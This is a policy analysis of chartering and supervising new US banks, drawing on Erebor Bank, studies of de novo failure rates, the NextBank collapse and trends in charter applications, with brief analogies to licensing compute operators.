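The bank's equity was about 35 percent of its assets at the end of March, according to Visbanking's *Erebor Bank Na*. Together with the deposit figure, this implies total assets of roughly $1.7 billion. If the third-quarter figures are right, the bank grew about fivefold in six months. Its first full examination was not due until February 2027.

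The 12 percent ratio does not appear to have limited Erebor's growth. At $8.67 billion of assets, the bank would need about $1.04 billion of tier 1 capital, far more than the $635 million it opened with, so it must have raised more if it was meeting the condition. In August it was close to raising $1.5 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Startup Bank Erebor Eyes Valuation of $8 Billion* (2026). Erebor has no holding company, so money from new shares goes directly into the bank. At 12 percent, $1.5 billion of new capital would support another $12.5 billion of assets.

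Based on the third-quarter figures, equity was at most $1.56 billion, or 18 percent of assets. That is comfortably above the minimum, but only about half the level in March. The minimum ratio ensured that owners' money grew along with deposits, which protects depositors and the insurance fund. But it slows a bank's growth only when capital is hard to raise, so it would do little to slow a compute operator with eager investors.

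Outsiders can't tell whether any of this growth counted as a significant deviation, because the approved forecasts are not public. Regulators may have expected a smaller bank, since the FDIC's $276 million minimum was enough for $2.3 billion of assets, but the minimum didn't have to match the forecasts. At the end of March, Erebor also had $603 million in brokered deposits, more than half of all its deposits. The OCC lists a shift toward such funding as an example of a deviation, though Erebor's plan may have included it from the start.

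The same uncertainty applies to new markets. In Globes' *Erebor Bank CEO* (2026), an interview published on December 3, the chief executive said the bank would serve Israel's defence industry. The OCC's letter described the target customers as technology companies and very wealthy individuals who use virtual currencies. But the letter only summarized the plan, and the full version may well cover foreign defence companies.

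Stenlund reported that critics have asked whether political connections helped Erebor win its charter so quickly. Examination reports are confidential, so the public can't easily judge how strictly the OCC has supervised the bank since.

Erebor was still losing money in the third quarter, when it spent about $1.63 on running costs for every dollar of revenue, according to Visbanking. In the first quarter it spent $2.32. The bank expects to be profitable by the end of 2026. If it makes a profit in the fourth quarter and in each of the next three, it will have its four profitable quarters by the end of September 2027, but it would still normally have to wait until February 2029 to leave de novo status.

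### From three years to seven and back

In August 2009, during the financial crisis, the FDIC extended the de novo period from three years to seven for the state-chartered banks it supervises. Through their seventh year, these banks were subject to the de novo rules on examinations and capital, among other requirements, and needed approval for major changes to their business plans.

The FDIC's main reason was that banks less than seven years old made up a disproportionate share of recent failures, and most of those failures came between the fourth and seventh years, just after the three-year period ended. The FDIC had also found that some new banks changed their plans in the first few years and took on more risk without adequate controls. The common problems it listed included rapid growth and heavy reliance on unstable funding such as brokered deposits.

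The agency went back to three years in April 2016. Its chairman, Martin Gruenberg, said this was appropriate given the environment at the time and stronger, more forward-looking supervision. By then very few new banks were opening, and bankers had complained that the longer period discouraged people from starting them.

In its 2016 explanation, the FDIC in effect judged that ordinary supervision had become good enough to catch problems in years four to seven, without disputing the 2009 finding about when new banks fail. That judgment may be right, but the crisis had passed and there were hardly any new banks to test it on.

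The OCC's exit tests partly address the same problem, because they let the agency keep a bank on probation if it is still unstable after three years. They would help less with a bank that grew quickly in a boom. Such a bank could easily show four profitable quarters, a settled management team and a plan that seemed to be working, and then leave probation shortly before its loans went bad.

### What Congress changed in 2026

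The 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act is mainly about housing, but it also loosens the rules for new banks. It became law on July 11, 2026 without the president's signature, according to Miller (2026) of the law firm Krieg DeVault. The House gave final approval to the Senate's version on June 23, according to the legislative history in govinfo's *21st Century ROAD to Housing Act* (2026), and the Congressional Record (2026) printed that version in full the same day.

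Section 908, which covers capital and business plans, allows regulators to give certain new banks two years to phase in federal capital requirements, starting the day their deposit insurance begins. Regulators "may issue rules" to create this phase-in but don't have to. A bank qualifies if it became insured between January 1, 2026 and December 31, 2028 and has less than $10 billion in total assets, counting its holding company, subsidiaries and affiliates. Erebor would qualify on its third-quarter figures, but it is close to the asset limit.

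S&P Global called the phase-in possibly the most important change for people hoping to start a bank, because they often name capital as the main obstacle. A bank with $20 million of capital can hold up to $250 million of assets at an 8 percent capital ratio. If the agencies let it start at, hypothetically, 5 percent, it could hold up to $400 million.

The phase-in would also weaken the leverage condition during the first two years, when regulators know least about the bank. Congress applied the phase-in to "any Federal capital requirements" that would otherwise apply, which may be broad enough to include the ratio in an individual approval letter. The agencies would have to settle in their rules whether it does.

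Section 908 also lets qualifying banks ask to deviate from their approved plans during the same two years. The regulator has 180 days to approve the request, approve it with conditions or deny it. If it denies the request, it must explain why and suggest changes that would make the request acceptable. The deadline is the new part. The OCC already approved deviations before the Act, though the Holland & Knight (2026) summary describes this part of Section 908 as allowing "approved business plan deviations".

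Congress made a drafting error in the deadline. A request counts as approved if the agency fails to act "within the 90-day period required under paragraph (2)", but the period in paragraph (2) is 180 days. A bank that went ahead on day 91 without an answer would take a legal risk, because the agency could argue that it had until day 180 to decide.

Whichever number is correct, a regulator that takes too long under the Act loses its chance to object. Erebor's approval letter instead requires the bank to wait until the OCC answers in writing, however long that takes. The Act's approach protects banks from indefinite delay, but an understaffed agency could approve a risky change by accident.

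A House bill, the Main Street Capital Access Act, would fix the mismatch by shortening the 180 days to 90. According to the House Rules Committee Democrats' *Comparative Print*, it would also open the pilot to banks insured after 2028. The capital and business-plan provisions would become permanent unless regulators jointly found, in the first half of 2031, that they had significantly harmed the safety and soundness of the banks using them.

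Section 907 of the Act requires regulators to review their application forms, assign a caseworker to any applicant who asks for one and, where possible, provide a list of recently approved banks willing to act as mentors. These measures could make it easier to apply without lowering the standard for approval. The Act also requires regulators to report within a year on why so few new banks opened in the previous decade. By the end of 2031, they must report on how the pilot affected the formation of new banks.

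## Have screening and probation kept new banks from failing?

New American banks rarely fail in their first three years, when they are normally on probation. Failures have usually come later, and in the main studies new banks eventually failed about two and a half to three and a half times as often as small established banks. Screening and supervision may still have prevented many failures, but nobody can say how many, because regulators screened every bank in the data.

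The best evidence comes from banks that opened in the early 1980s, shortly before a wave of bank failures, and from banks that opened in the years before the 2008 financial crisis.

### How the risk changes with age

DeYoung (2000), in *For How Long Are Newly Chartered Banks Financially Fragile?*, compared 1,664 banks that opened between 1980 and 1985, almost all the new commercial banks of those years, with 2,047 established banks in the same local markets. The established banks were each at least 20 years old and had less than $100 million in assets. DeYoung tracked both groups for 14 years and counted a bank as failed if its regulator declared it insolvent, if it needed a rescue, or if another bank bought it soon after its net worth fell below 1 percent of its assets.

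About 23 percent of the new banks failed, compared with 8 percent of the established ones. Other banks bought another 46 percent of the new banks, and the remaining 31 percent survived to the end of the study.

DeYoung estimated a hazard rate, which is the chance that a bank fails in a particular quarter if it has survived until then. The new banks' rate was close to zero for about two years and stayed below the established banks' rate for four and three-quarter years. It peaked at 10 percent after nine years, twice the established banks' peak, and then fell back toward their level. The published version, *The failure of new entrants in commercial banking markets* (DeYoung, 2003), describes the same pattern, with new banks eventually becoming as likely to fail as established ones.

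*The Determinants of De Novo Bank Survival*, by DeYoung, Hasan and Hunter, compared 656 banks that opened in 1984 and 1985 with 1,288 established ones. The new banks' hazard rate rose to match the established banks' rate after about five years and was double it after about seven. The larger study covers nearly all of the same new banks, so the two are not independent tests.

The hazard rates are easy to misread. If 5 percent of all established banks had failed in a single quarter, with similar rates in the quarters around it, far more than 8 percent would have failed in 14 years. The rates make sense only for the banks that would fail sooner or later, because the statistical model estimates separately how many banks will ever fail and when those banks do so. The risk for an average surviving bank combines the two:

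$$\text{risk per quarter} = \frac{\delta f(t)}{(1-\delta)+\delta S(t)}$$

Here δ is the share of banks that will eventually fail, f(t) is the share of those that fail in quarter t, and S(t) is the share of them still open. The top line counts the banks failing in that quarter, and the bottom line counts all the banks still open, including those that will never fail. DeYoung and colleagues estimated δ at about 28 percent for new banks and 9 percent for established ones. Seven years after opening, f(t) for the new banks was about 4.4 percent and S(t) about 30 percent, so the risk was:

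$$\frac{0.283 \times 0.044}{0.717 + 0.283 \times 0.30} \approx 1.5\%$$

The same calculation for other ages gives the following risks. For the established banks, the years run from the start of 1985.

| Years since start | New banks, risk per quarter | Established banks, risk per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| 6 | 2.0% | 0.2% |
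| 7 | 1.5% | 0.2% |

By this measure, the new banks became riskier than the established ones after about three and a half years instead of five, and their risk peaked at about six. Applying the same method to the larger study shortens the time to just over three years. In both cases, the period of higher risk began after a three-year probation would have ended.

The larger study's estimates also imply that, of the new banks that eventually failed, only about 2 percent did so in their first three years, and half had failed by the time they were almost seven. The 2 percent is approximate because the type of curve DeYoung used has to start at zero, but the banks' financial accounts also suggest that early failures should be rare.

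### Why the trouble comes late

A new bank starts with plenty of capital and no bad loans. Both advantages disappear in the next few years.

Suppose a bank opens with $10 million of capital and soon has $20 million of assets. Its capital ratio is 50 percent, so it could lose nearly half its assets before it ran out of money. It then loses $1 million while it builds up its business, and grows to $110 million of assets. Its ratio is now about 8 percent:

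$$\frac{\$10\text{ million} - \$1\text{ million}}{\$110\text{ million}} \approx 8.2\%$$

Real new banks have followed much the same path. The typical bank in the 1984–85 group lost money until it was about 18 months old, and its capital ratio fell slightly below that of established banks after about three years. The new banks' assets initially grew by an average of 183 percent a year, compared with 8 percent for the established banks.

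Loans also take time to go bad, because even a borrower who should not have received a loan can usually make the first payments. DeYoung found that the typical new bank had no problem loans in its first year, but after three or four years its share of problem loans had reached the average for established banks. It was still less profitable than they were at that point, so it was slower to replace any capital it lost.

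A new bank's risk of failure depends on the economy as well as the bank's age. DeYoung split the new banks into three groups by opening date. Bank failures peaked in 1988–89, when the banks that had opened in 1980 and 1981 were around seven or eight years old. The hazard rate for this group peaked at about 5 percent, much like that of established banks. The peak was 10 percent for banks that opened in 1982 and 1983, and 14 percent for those that opened in 1984 and 1985. A few more years in operation before the recession evidently made new banks much less likely to fail.

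So no fixed probation period is right for every new bank. A bank that opens early in a long boom may be sturdy by its first recession, while one that opens late may still be fragile, and a regulator can't know which kind it is approving.

### Banks that opened before the 2008 crisis

*The Entry, Performance, and Risk Profile of De Novo Banks* (Lee and Yom 2016), a study by two FDIC economists, examined 1,042 community banks that opened between 2000 and 2008. By September 2014, 133 of them (12.8 percent) had failed, compared with 4.9 percent of small established banks. Another 205 had closed without failing, nearly all through mergers.

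The failed banks were on average a little over seven years old (29 quarters) when they failed. Their finances began to deteriorate about three years earlier, at roughly four and a quarter years of age. Three years of close supervision would therefore have ended about a year before such a bank began to decline. The average age partly reflects when the crisis struck, though, because few banks of any age failed before 2008.

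Five years before they failed, the failed banks had been more profitable than the banks that survived or merged. A bank that failed at the average age would have been open a little over two years at that point and still on probation. Construction lending probably explains part of this. The failed banks had lent heavily to builders and developers, and such loans can look healthy for years because the bank often lends the developer extra money to cover the interest until the project is finished. No payment is late, even if the project is in trouble.

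In a property boom, a bank making such loans could therefore pass the OCC's test of four profitable quarters sooner than a cautious competitor. Examiners also tend to find it harder to criticise a profitable bank.

The FDIC knew well before the crisis that three years of probation was short. Yom (2005), in *Recently Chartered Banks' Vulnerability to Real Estate Crisis*, reported that the agency treated banks as young until age eight in its off-site monitoring, because research, including DeYoung's, had found that new banks need more than three years to mature. The formal probation still stayed at three years until 2009.

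These failures did limited damage, costing the insurance fund an estimated $8.9 billion, or about $67 million each. New banks accounted for 27 percent of all bank failures from 2008 to 2015 but only 14.3 percent of the cost, because they were small. The failure of one large lender, IndyMac, cost more than $12 billion. A regulator can approve new banks knowing that some will fail, as long as it keeps them small until they have proved themselves. This approach would suit compute operators less well if the theft of a single model could do great harm.

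### Does it matter who supervises a new bank?

In the working paper *Recent De Novo Bank Failures*, OCC economist Whalen (2012) examined whether a new bank's choice of supervisor affected its chance of failing. A bank with a state charter answers to its state and either the FDIC or the Federal Reserve instead of the OCC, and any bank can apply to switch supervisors later. Some observers worry that agencies competing for banks will supervise them leniently.

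Of the 1,015 banks in the sample, which opened between mid-1996 and early 2003, 59 had failed by mid-2010 and more than 350 had merged into other institutions. About 5 percent of the banks that started with national charters failed, compared with 6 percent of those that started with state charters, a difference too small to mean much.

Banks that switched regulators generally failed more often than those that stayed. Of the 32 that gave up a national charter for a state one, 5 failed (15.6 percent), compared with 3.7 percent of national banks that stayed with the OCC. State banks that moved between the FDIC and the Federal Reserve also failed more often; 4 of 36 did. Both types of switch were still associated with a higher risk of failure after Whalen allowed for differences in capital, profits, bad loans and construction lending. None of the seven state banks that moved to the OCC failed.

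The number of failures among the switchers is very small, and the OCC had an interest in the result. The pattern also has more than one possible explanation. Some banks may have left to escape an examiner's hard questions, while others may have already been struggling and hoped that lower fees would help. Either way, a request to change supervisors is a reasonable warning sign. Since 2010, a bank's current supervisor has been able to block the move if the bank is weak. Banks that left the OCC did so after about six years on average, so most had probably finished probation.

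The studies' overall failure rates compare as follows.

| Study | New banks opened | Number | Followed until | New banks that failed | Established banks that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeYoung | 1980–85 | 1,664 | 14 years after opening, roughly | 23% | 8% |
| DeYoung and colleagues | 1984–85 | 656 | End of 1998 | 23.5% | 6.6% |
| Whalen | 1996–2003 | 1,015 | Mid-2010 | 5.8% | No comparison group |
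| Lee and Yom | 2000–08 | 1,042 | September 2014 | 12.8% | 4.9% |

The banks Whalen studied were between seven and fourteen years old by 2010, so many had matured before the crisis. That may be why fewer of them failed, although the study's count also ended while banks were still failing in large numbers.

### Which protective rules helped?

Some states tried to protect new banks by banning their sale for several years, to keep out speculators who wanted a charter only to sell it. DeYoung found that new banks in these states were more likely to fail, probably because a struggling bank could not be sold to a stronger one in time, which would have been one of the safest ways for it to close.

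The evidence on capital is mixed. In DeYoung's larger study, new banks with little capital at the end of their first year were more likely to fail in the long run, while capital made no clear difference for established banks. DeYoung took this as support for the higher capital minimum that regulators began to impose on new banks in the 1990s. But in the smaller group, DeYoung and colleagues found that capital did not predict which banks would fail. More capital only delayed failure, which gave regulators more time to deal with a troubled bank.

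The larger study deserves more weight because it covers more banks and a wider range of conditions. But it does not prove that forcing a bank to hold more capital makes it safer, because founders who can raise a lot of money may also be better bankers, and their banks might have survived with less. Even the more modest finding is useful, since an extra year gives a regulator time to look for a buyer for the bank.

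Strict limits on the number of banks did not clearly reduce failures. When chartering national banks in the early 1980s, the OCC generally let the market decide whether a town could support another bank, while many states refused a charter if they thought existing banks already met local needs. DeYoung found no significant difference in failure rates between new national banks and new state banks after controlling for other factors.

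Until Congress changed the law in 1991, national banks also received deposit insurance automatically with their charter, while state banks outside the Federal Reserve System needed separate approval from the FDIC. This extra review had no obvious effect on failures, but that is weak evidence against screening because the OCC still reviewed the managers and plans of every national bank. The comparison is mainly between two kinds of screening, and founders chose which one to face.

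DeYoung's most encouraging result for supervisors is that they can learn a good deal about a new bank's prospects within a year of its opening, even if the bank won't fail for another six years. DeYoung tested 17 features of new banks, mostly measured at the end of the first year, and found that 10 were related to long-run survival. For example, new banks that had lent out a large share of their assets, or already had bad loans, were more likely to fail. For established banks, only 4 of 15 features were related to survival.

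### What the studies can't show

A fair test would compare screened banks with similar banks that opened without screening, but no such group exists. The studies also leave out the people whom regulators turned away and those who gave up before applying, so they can't show screening's successes if it works mainly by stopping the worst proposals.

DeYoung and colleagues point out that new banks seem to do better than other new businesses, and credit this partly to strict entry rules. Raw figures from the US Small Business Administration suggested that at least 60 percent of small firms started in 1977–78 failed within six years. But one researcher argued that such figures were much too high and that, at best, about 18 percent of new firms fail within eight years. Compared with that estimate, new banks' 23 percent failure rate over 14 years that included a banking crisis is good but not exceptional.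 Banks also differ from other small firms in many ways besides screening, most obviously in having insured deposits.

The low failure rate in the first few years is similarly hard to interpret. It could reflect good supervision, but new banks also have more capital and younger loans at that age. Banks that opened in the 1980s also rarely failed in their first three years, even though most opened before regulators introduced the special three-year capital minimum. Their failures rose later, although no such minimum had expired. So capital and young loans probably explain most of the pattern, but closer supervision may have helped.

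It is also unclear whether the stricter rules of the 1990s reduced failures. New banks failed about 2.9 times as often as established ones in DeYoung's study and 2.6 times as often in Lee and Yom's. The improvement is small, but the two crises were different, and Lee and Yom followed many of their banks for a shorter time. New banks might have done far worse after 2008 under the old rules.

Finally, the failure rate is an incomplete measure of how many new banks went wrong, because it leaves out troubled banks that were bought. Nearly 40 percent of the acquired new banks in Lee and Yom's sample had one of the three worst ratings on a five-point scale at their last examination. Some would probably have failed if nobody had bought them, so the mergers were a good outcome for the insurance fund.

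### Two banks that failed early

Some new banks fail almost at once, which averages don't show. Alpha Bank and Trust opened in Georgia in 2006 and failed in 2008, before it was three years old, so a longer probation would have made no difference. It opened too late to mature before the property market collapsed, and its location was bad too. Of the 112 new community banks that opened in Georgia between 2000 and 2008, 42 failed, more than in any other state.

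NextBank, an internet credit card bank, failed even though the economy was much stronger. Its parent company, NextCard of San Francisco, had launched a Visa card in December 1997 that people could apply for entirely online. Software checked an applicant's credit and usually gave a provisional answer in less than 30 seconds. Another bank made the loans at first, but NextCard wanted its own bank and applied to the OCC for a charter in December 1998.

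The OCC's *Conditional Approval #312* (May 8, 1999) describes a careful review. The OCC interviewed the founders, studied their existing card business and tested their financial forecasts. Most of the managers had worked together at Providian, a large credit card bank. NextCard had about 40,000 active accounts and $125 million in card loans, and it expected the bank to become profitable within three years. The OCC called NextCard's lending criteria conservative and concluded that the bank had a reasonable likelihood of success.

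The OCC set conditions suited to NextCard's business. The bank had to start with at least $31.1 million in capital. It planned to sell many of its card loans to investors, which would take them off its books, so an ordinary capital ratio would not have counted them. For three years, the OCC therefore required capital of at least 6.5 percent of all the loans the bank managed, including those it had sold. It also limited such sales to 73 percent of the card loans.

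Instead of opening the new bank, NextCard then bought an existing one, Textron National Bank, which had less than $3 million in assets according to InternetNews' *NextCard To Acquire Textron National Bank*. Its finance chief told Bloom, in *In Brief*, that access to insured deposits would give NextCard more flexibility in meeting its "aggressive growth plans". The OCC allowed the purchase on September 15, 1999, and NextCard completed it the next day.

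The approval letter, the OCC's *Corporate Decision #99-30* (1999), lists the executives and directors whom the OCC had accepted but repeats none of the conditions from May. The OCC may have applied similar limits another way. But a company that buys a licensed firm instead of starting one may avoid the rules for newcomers. Any charter for compute operators would therefore have to treat a change of owner much like a new application.

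The card business grew about twentyfold. By the time the bank failed, it had about 800,000 cardholders, according to InternetNews' *Feds Nix NextCards*. The growth did not bring profits, and the borrowers were worse credit risks than the business plan had projected. In its closure statement, the OCC (2002) said the bank had inadequate risk controls and had failed to recognise how bad its loans were.

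The OCC took its first major step on October 26, 2000, 13 months after the purchase, when it pressed the board into adopting a detailed plan to fix these problems. The bank could not carry out the plan. At the next examination that led to action, examiners found that the bank had been buying back some unpaid loans it had sold to investors, at full price, by labelling them as fraud when the customers had just failed to pay. The bank therefore still bore the risk of the loans it had sold and needed capital to cover them.

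Once the bank corrected its accounts and set aside more for bad loans, it was seriously short of capital. On November 15, 2001, the OCC ordered it to raise its core capital to 12 percent of its risk-weighted assets or arrange a sale or closure that would cost the FDIC nothing. The order (OCC 2001) gave it 45 days to submit a plan for restoring its capital. NextCard looked for a buyer but found none. On January 12, 2002, it told the OCC that it could not produce a plan, and the OCC closed the bank on February 7.

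NextBank lasted less than two and a half years under its new owner. It used up $300 million of capital from its parent company, NextCard, almost ten times the starting capital that the original plan required. At the end of 2001 it had about $550 million in deposits. NextCard's ability to keep raising money, which the OCC had counted as a strength in 1999, let the bank keep growing while it lost money.

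When a bank failure costs the insurance fund a large amount, the law requires an inspector general to investigate the bank and its regulator. The Treasury Department's Office of Inspector General (OIG) published its *Material loss review of NextBank, NA* in November 2002. The OIG's *Safety, Soundness, and Accessibility of Financial Services* (2004) compared NextBank with six other expensive failures. By then, NextBank's estimated loss to the fund was $259 million, nearly half its deposits.

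The inspector general faulted the OCC as well as NextBank's managers. Examiners had missed warning signs, had not checked some of the information the bank gave them, and had not followed up properly on earlier criticisms. The OCC had too few examiners, or too few with the right experience, and had not used tougher enforcement measures when it should have. Among the seven failed banks, it was not unusual for one to be rated satisfactory at one examination and be close to insolvency at the next.

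These reviews cover only failures that caused the deposit insurance fund large losses, so they leave out banks whose problems examiners fixed in time. Even so, NextBank shows the limits of a good entry review. The OCC had identified the main risks in May 1999, including untested loans and heavy reliance on selling them. But it did not discover how much risk the bank was carrying until late 2001, when too little capital was left to save it.

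## What does strict screening cost in banks that never open?

After 2010, Americans almost stopped opening banks. Stricter regulation may explain part of the decline, but interest rates were extremely low and technology increasingly favoured large banks. Nobody has convincingly separated these causes. The best evidence on entry barriers comes from the nineteenth century, when a new national bank needed twice as much capital in some towns as in others of almost the same size. The higher requirement kept new banks out and seems to have slowed lending, but existing banks in the towns subject to it failed less often.

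### How new charters dried up and came back

The United States gained an average of more than 130 new banks a year from 1976 to 2009, but only four in total from 2010 to 2015. These counts exclude new subsidiaries of existing banks. They come from *Where Are All the New Banks?* (Adams and Gramlich, 2014), a working paper by two Federal Reserve economists, who later updated it.

Bank formation had slumped before, most recently after the banking crisis of the 1980s and early 1990s, but had always recovered with the economy, according to the FDIC's *De Novo Banks* (2016). This slump lasted much longer. Hill counted 86 new banks in the 15 years from the start of 2010 (*FDIC Acting Chairman Travis Hill Remarks at the American Bankers Association Washington Summit*), fewer than the 93 or more that opened in each year from 1995 to 2007.

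Applications for national bank charters, including those for trust banks, peaked at 138 in 1998, and there were still 57 in 2006, according to the OCC's *De Novo Bank Charters* (2026).

| Year | Applications | Approvals | Year | Applications | Approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 47 | 40 | 2017 | 2 | 2 |
| 2008 | 42 | 28 | 2018 | 5 | 3 |
| 2009 | 22 | 13 | 2019 | 4 | 2 |
| 2010 | 15 | 9 | 2020 | 15 | 6 |
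| 2011 | 1 | 1 | 2021 | 6 | 2 |
| 2012 | 0 | 0 | 2022 | 6 | 5 |
| 2013 | 2 | 1 | 2023 | 5 | 2 |
| 2014 | 0 | 0 | 2024 | 1 | 0 |
| 2015 | 0 | 0 | 2025 | 18 | 7 |
| 2016 | 1 | 1 | 2026 (to August 5) | 22 | 14 |

In an August 2026 news release, the OCC said it had received an average of fewer than four applications a year "from 2011 through 2014". That is true, but its own table shows only three applications in those four years combined. The OCC probably meant 2024, because the average from 2011 to 2024 was 3.4 a year.

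The same release highlighted 40 applications in 18 months, which matches the table's total for 2025 and 2026. But many of the new applicants differ from the kind of bank that had disappeared. Companies offering digital-asset services filed a dozen applications between early January and mid-June 2026, counting conversions of existing firms, according to *Applicants Race To Secure National Bank Charters* (Stewart, 2026). Lawyers and consultants told Stewart that interest in starting traditional community banks was much weaker, and that many applicants were hurrying to finish while President Trump was in office. Some companies with conditional approval never received final approval after President Biden took office.

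### The case against the regulators

The officials now in charge blame their predecessors. Jonathan Gould, the head of the OCC, said that for more than a decade regulators had signalled that would-be founders "need not apply". Hill noted that 44 of the 86 new banks opened between 2019 and 2022, and largely credited changes that Jelena McWilliams, an earlier FDIC chairman, made to the agency's process and attitude. Both were defending their own policies, but they also know better than most people how their agencies treated applicants.

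*De Novo Community Bank Formation*, from the community bankers' trade group ICBA, calls raising capital the biggest obstacle to starting a bank and puts the FDIC's expectation at $15 million to $30 million, far more than before the 2008 crisis. A new bank must start with enough capital to keep its leverage ratio at 8 percent or more for three years, so it has to raise money at the outset to support assets it may not have until its third year.

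Suppose the founders expect the bank to have $300 million of assets by then. They need $24 million of capital at the start, even if the bank has only $60 million of assets after a year. If it earned a respectable 1 percent on those assets, its $600,000 profit would be a return of just 2.5 percent on the owners' money, and investors can easily do better elsewhere. If the bank needed capital of only 8 percent of its current assets, or $4.8 million, the same profit would be a 12.5 percent return.

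ICBA wants the requirement to start at 6 percent and rise to 8 percent by the third year. Congress authorised a two-year phase-in in the 2026 housing act. ICBA also argues that holding a bank to its original plan for the whole de novo period delays profitability.

### How much did low interest rates explain?

Adams and Gramlich emphasise the economy instead. Banks earn much of their income from the gap between the interest they receive and the interest they pay depositors. That gap narrows when rates are near zero, because banks can hardly cut deposit rates below zero. New banks also lack the older loans, made when rates were higher, that established banks still hold. And they keep more of their money in short-term lending to other banks, about 22 percent of assets in their first year compared with 4 percent at small established banks.

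Adams and Gramlich estimated how likely new banks were to open in each of about 3,100 counties each year. Their model used local population and income, along with the federal funds rate, an overnight interest rate between banks that the Federal Reserve steers. One version added unemployment and late payments on debt. The model also included a variable marking the years from 2010 on, to capture whatever else had changed after the crisis, including regulation.

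With the economy of 2006, the last year before the crisis affected banking, the model predicted 136 new banks. The actual number was 145. With the economy of 2013 and the switch off, it predicted 34:

$$\frac{136-34}{136} = 75\%$$

So about three quarters of the new banks would have disappeared even without any new regulation.

It is tempting to blame regulation for the other quarter, but that doesn't follow. With the switch on and the healthy economy of 2006, the model predicted only 9 new banks, a fall of 94 percent. The two percentages can add up to more than 100 because a weak economy and a strict regulator may each deter the same founder. Their combined effect is roughly:

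$$136 \times 0.25 \times 0.06 \approx 2$$

That is close to what happened. But the switch captures the new rules together with anything else that began around 2010, such as investors' greater fear of risk. Adams and Gramlich therefore concluded that regulation alone could have caused anywhere from 0 to 93 percent of the decline. If the switch captured only regulation, the rules kept out about 32 banks a year even in the weak economy of 2013.

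Adams and Gramlich had other reasons to doubt that rules for new banks were the main cause of the drop in new banks. Existing banks had also sharply reduced their expansion into new areas, even though the seven-year probation the FDIC introduced in 2009 did not affect them. Banks' running costs, which include much of the cost of compliance, had not clearly risen as a share of assets. This evidence on costs is weaker than it looks, though, because it covers only banks that opened and leaves out founders who gave up after seeing the likely legal bill.

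The 75 percent estimate also depends on how the model treats very low rates. It uses the logarithm of the rate, so a fall from 1.1 to 0.1 percent counts for more than a fall from 5 to 1.1 percent. The rate was never below 1.1 percent in the pre-crisis years that Adams and Gramlich studied, so there was little evidence to check this against. When they used the rate itself, the economy explained less of the decline. In most other versions of the model, it explained between 61 and 86 percent.

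### Rates rose, but new banks did not return

In 2016, the FDIC predicted from this work that, if the model was right, new charters should increase as interest rates returned to normal. Rates reached 2.5 percent in 2018, fell back to zero in 2020 and passed 5 percent in 2023. Only nine banks opened in 2023, according to *Determinants of De Novo Bank Formation* (Jones, Myers and Wilkinson, 2026), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City.

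The OCC's figures fit the prediction even less well. The OCC received 15 applications in 2020, when rates were near zero, and only six in 2023 and 2024 combined, when rates were high. Then, under a new administration, it received 18 in 2025. This suggests that regulators' attitudes do influence who applies. But the numbers are small, and crypto companies may have had business reasons to want a charter then.

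Jones and colleagues think technology is the main reason for the long decline. Online and mobile banking let a large bank serve a town without a branch there, so a new local bank has less protection from distant competitors. They compared the number of new banks each year from 1960 to 2023 with measures of the economy, regulation, demographics and business investment in information technology, and found that technology had the largest effect.

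Opening capital also mattered. The article's model predicts 16 new banks a year under 2023 conditions. Cutting average opening capital by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it typically varied over the period, would add seven. Cutting the number of pages in the Federal Register, where the government publishes its rules, by one standard deviation would add four. Doing both would add 13, though the article's conclusion puts the increase at only five or six for what appears to be the same change. Either way, the total would be far below the average of 185 new banks a year from 1960 to 2006.

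These estimates are rough. Technology spending has grown for decades, so its apparent effect may come from something else that grew over the same period. The page count covers rules for the whole economy, most of which don't concern banks. Still, easier screening alone seems unlikely to bring back the old numbers of new banks.

Some people who might once have started a bank now buy one. In early 2026, investors led by former executives of Iberiabank raised more than $225 million to buy the owner of a small Louisiana bank with $490 million in assets, Stewart reports. Deals like this bring new managers and money into banking, but they don't add a competitor.

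### An experiment from the nineteenth century

The ideal test of an entry barrier would raise it in some towns at random and leave it alone in others. American banking law in the late nineteenth century came close to this. The founders of a national bank needed at least $50,000 of capital in a town of up to 6,000 people, $100,000 in a larger one, and more still in a place with over 50,000. The minimum depended on the town's population in the latest census. If the census counted 6,100 people instead of 5,900, the minimum for a new bank doubled, while existing banks did not have to add capital.

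Carlson, Correia and Luck used this rule in *The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability* (2022) to compare towns just above the threshold with towns just below it. They collected the yearly balance sheets of every national bank from 1867 to 1904 and followed the towns for a decade after each of three censuses. Towns on either side of the threshold had similar railway access, numbers of banks and past loan growth, so later differences between them probably came from the capital rule. The rule mattered to founders, since more than two thirds of new banks opened with exactly the minimum capital.

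Over the next decade, towns just above the line gained 0.21 to 0.27 fewer national banks than towns just below it, or about one fewer for every four towns. This is a large difference because nearly all the towns started with only one or two national banks. State-chartered banks did not noticeably make up the difference.

The higher barrier also slowed lending growth at existing banks. Their lending grew by 12 to 15 percentage points less over the decade, when average growth was about 27 percent. In an earlier draft of the paper, Carlson and colleagues found that the slowdown began soon after the census, before many new banks could have opened, and that it also appeared in towns where no new bank opened. So existing banks seem to have lent more when they thought a new competitor was likely to arrive.

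Local economies also suffered. The draft estimated that after ten years, farm output per person was $15 to $18 lower in counties with towns just above the line, against an average of about $60. The results for manufacturing were mixed.

But the protected banks were safer. They held more capital relative to their loans, and their failure rate over the decade was about 8 percentage points lower than that of banks just below the line. The average failure rate across the sample was only 4 percent. One likely reason is that a bank with little competition can expect good profits for years, so it has more to lose by taking big risks.

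Calef, Chzhen and colleagues (2023), in *A Comment on "The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability"*, reran the analysis and reproduced nearly all the published results. The effect on lending was less robust than the others. When they dropped the most extreme 1 percent of values at each end, it shrank to between 7 and 11 points and mostly lost statistical significance.

Opponents of strict screening can cite this study as evidence that a barrier to new banks left customers with less credit, even in towns where nobody would have opened one. Supporters can cite its finding that easy entry made existing banks more likely to fail, a danger that studies of new banks' own failures would miss. The study is limited evidence for either side because the barrier was purely financial. Founders who could raise $100,000 were not necessarily more honest or competent than those who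 could raise $50,000, whereas modern regulators try to judge those qualities. The study also covers a time before deposit insurance, so its results may not apply to modern banks.

### Costs that leave no record

NextBank's failure led to an official investigation. An official who approves a bad bank may have to explain the decision to an inspector general, but will probably never hear again about a good bank they discouraged from opening. Regulators therefore have a reason to be stricter than the public interest requires.

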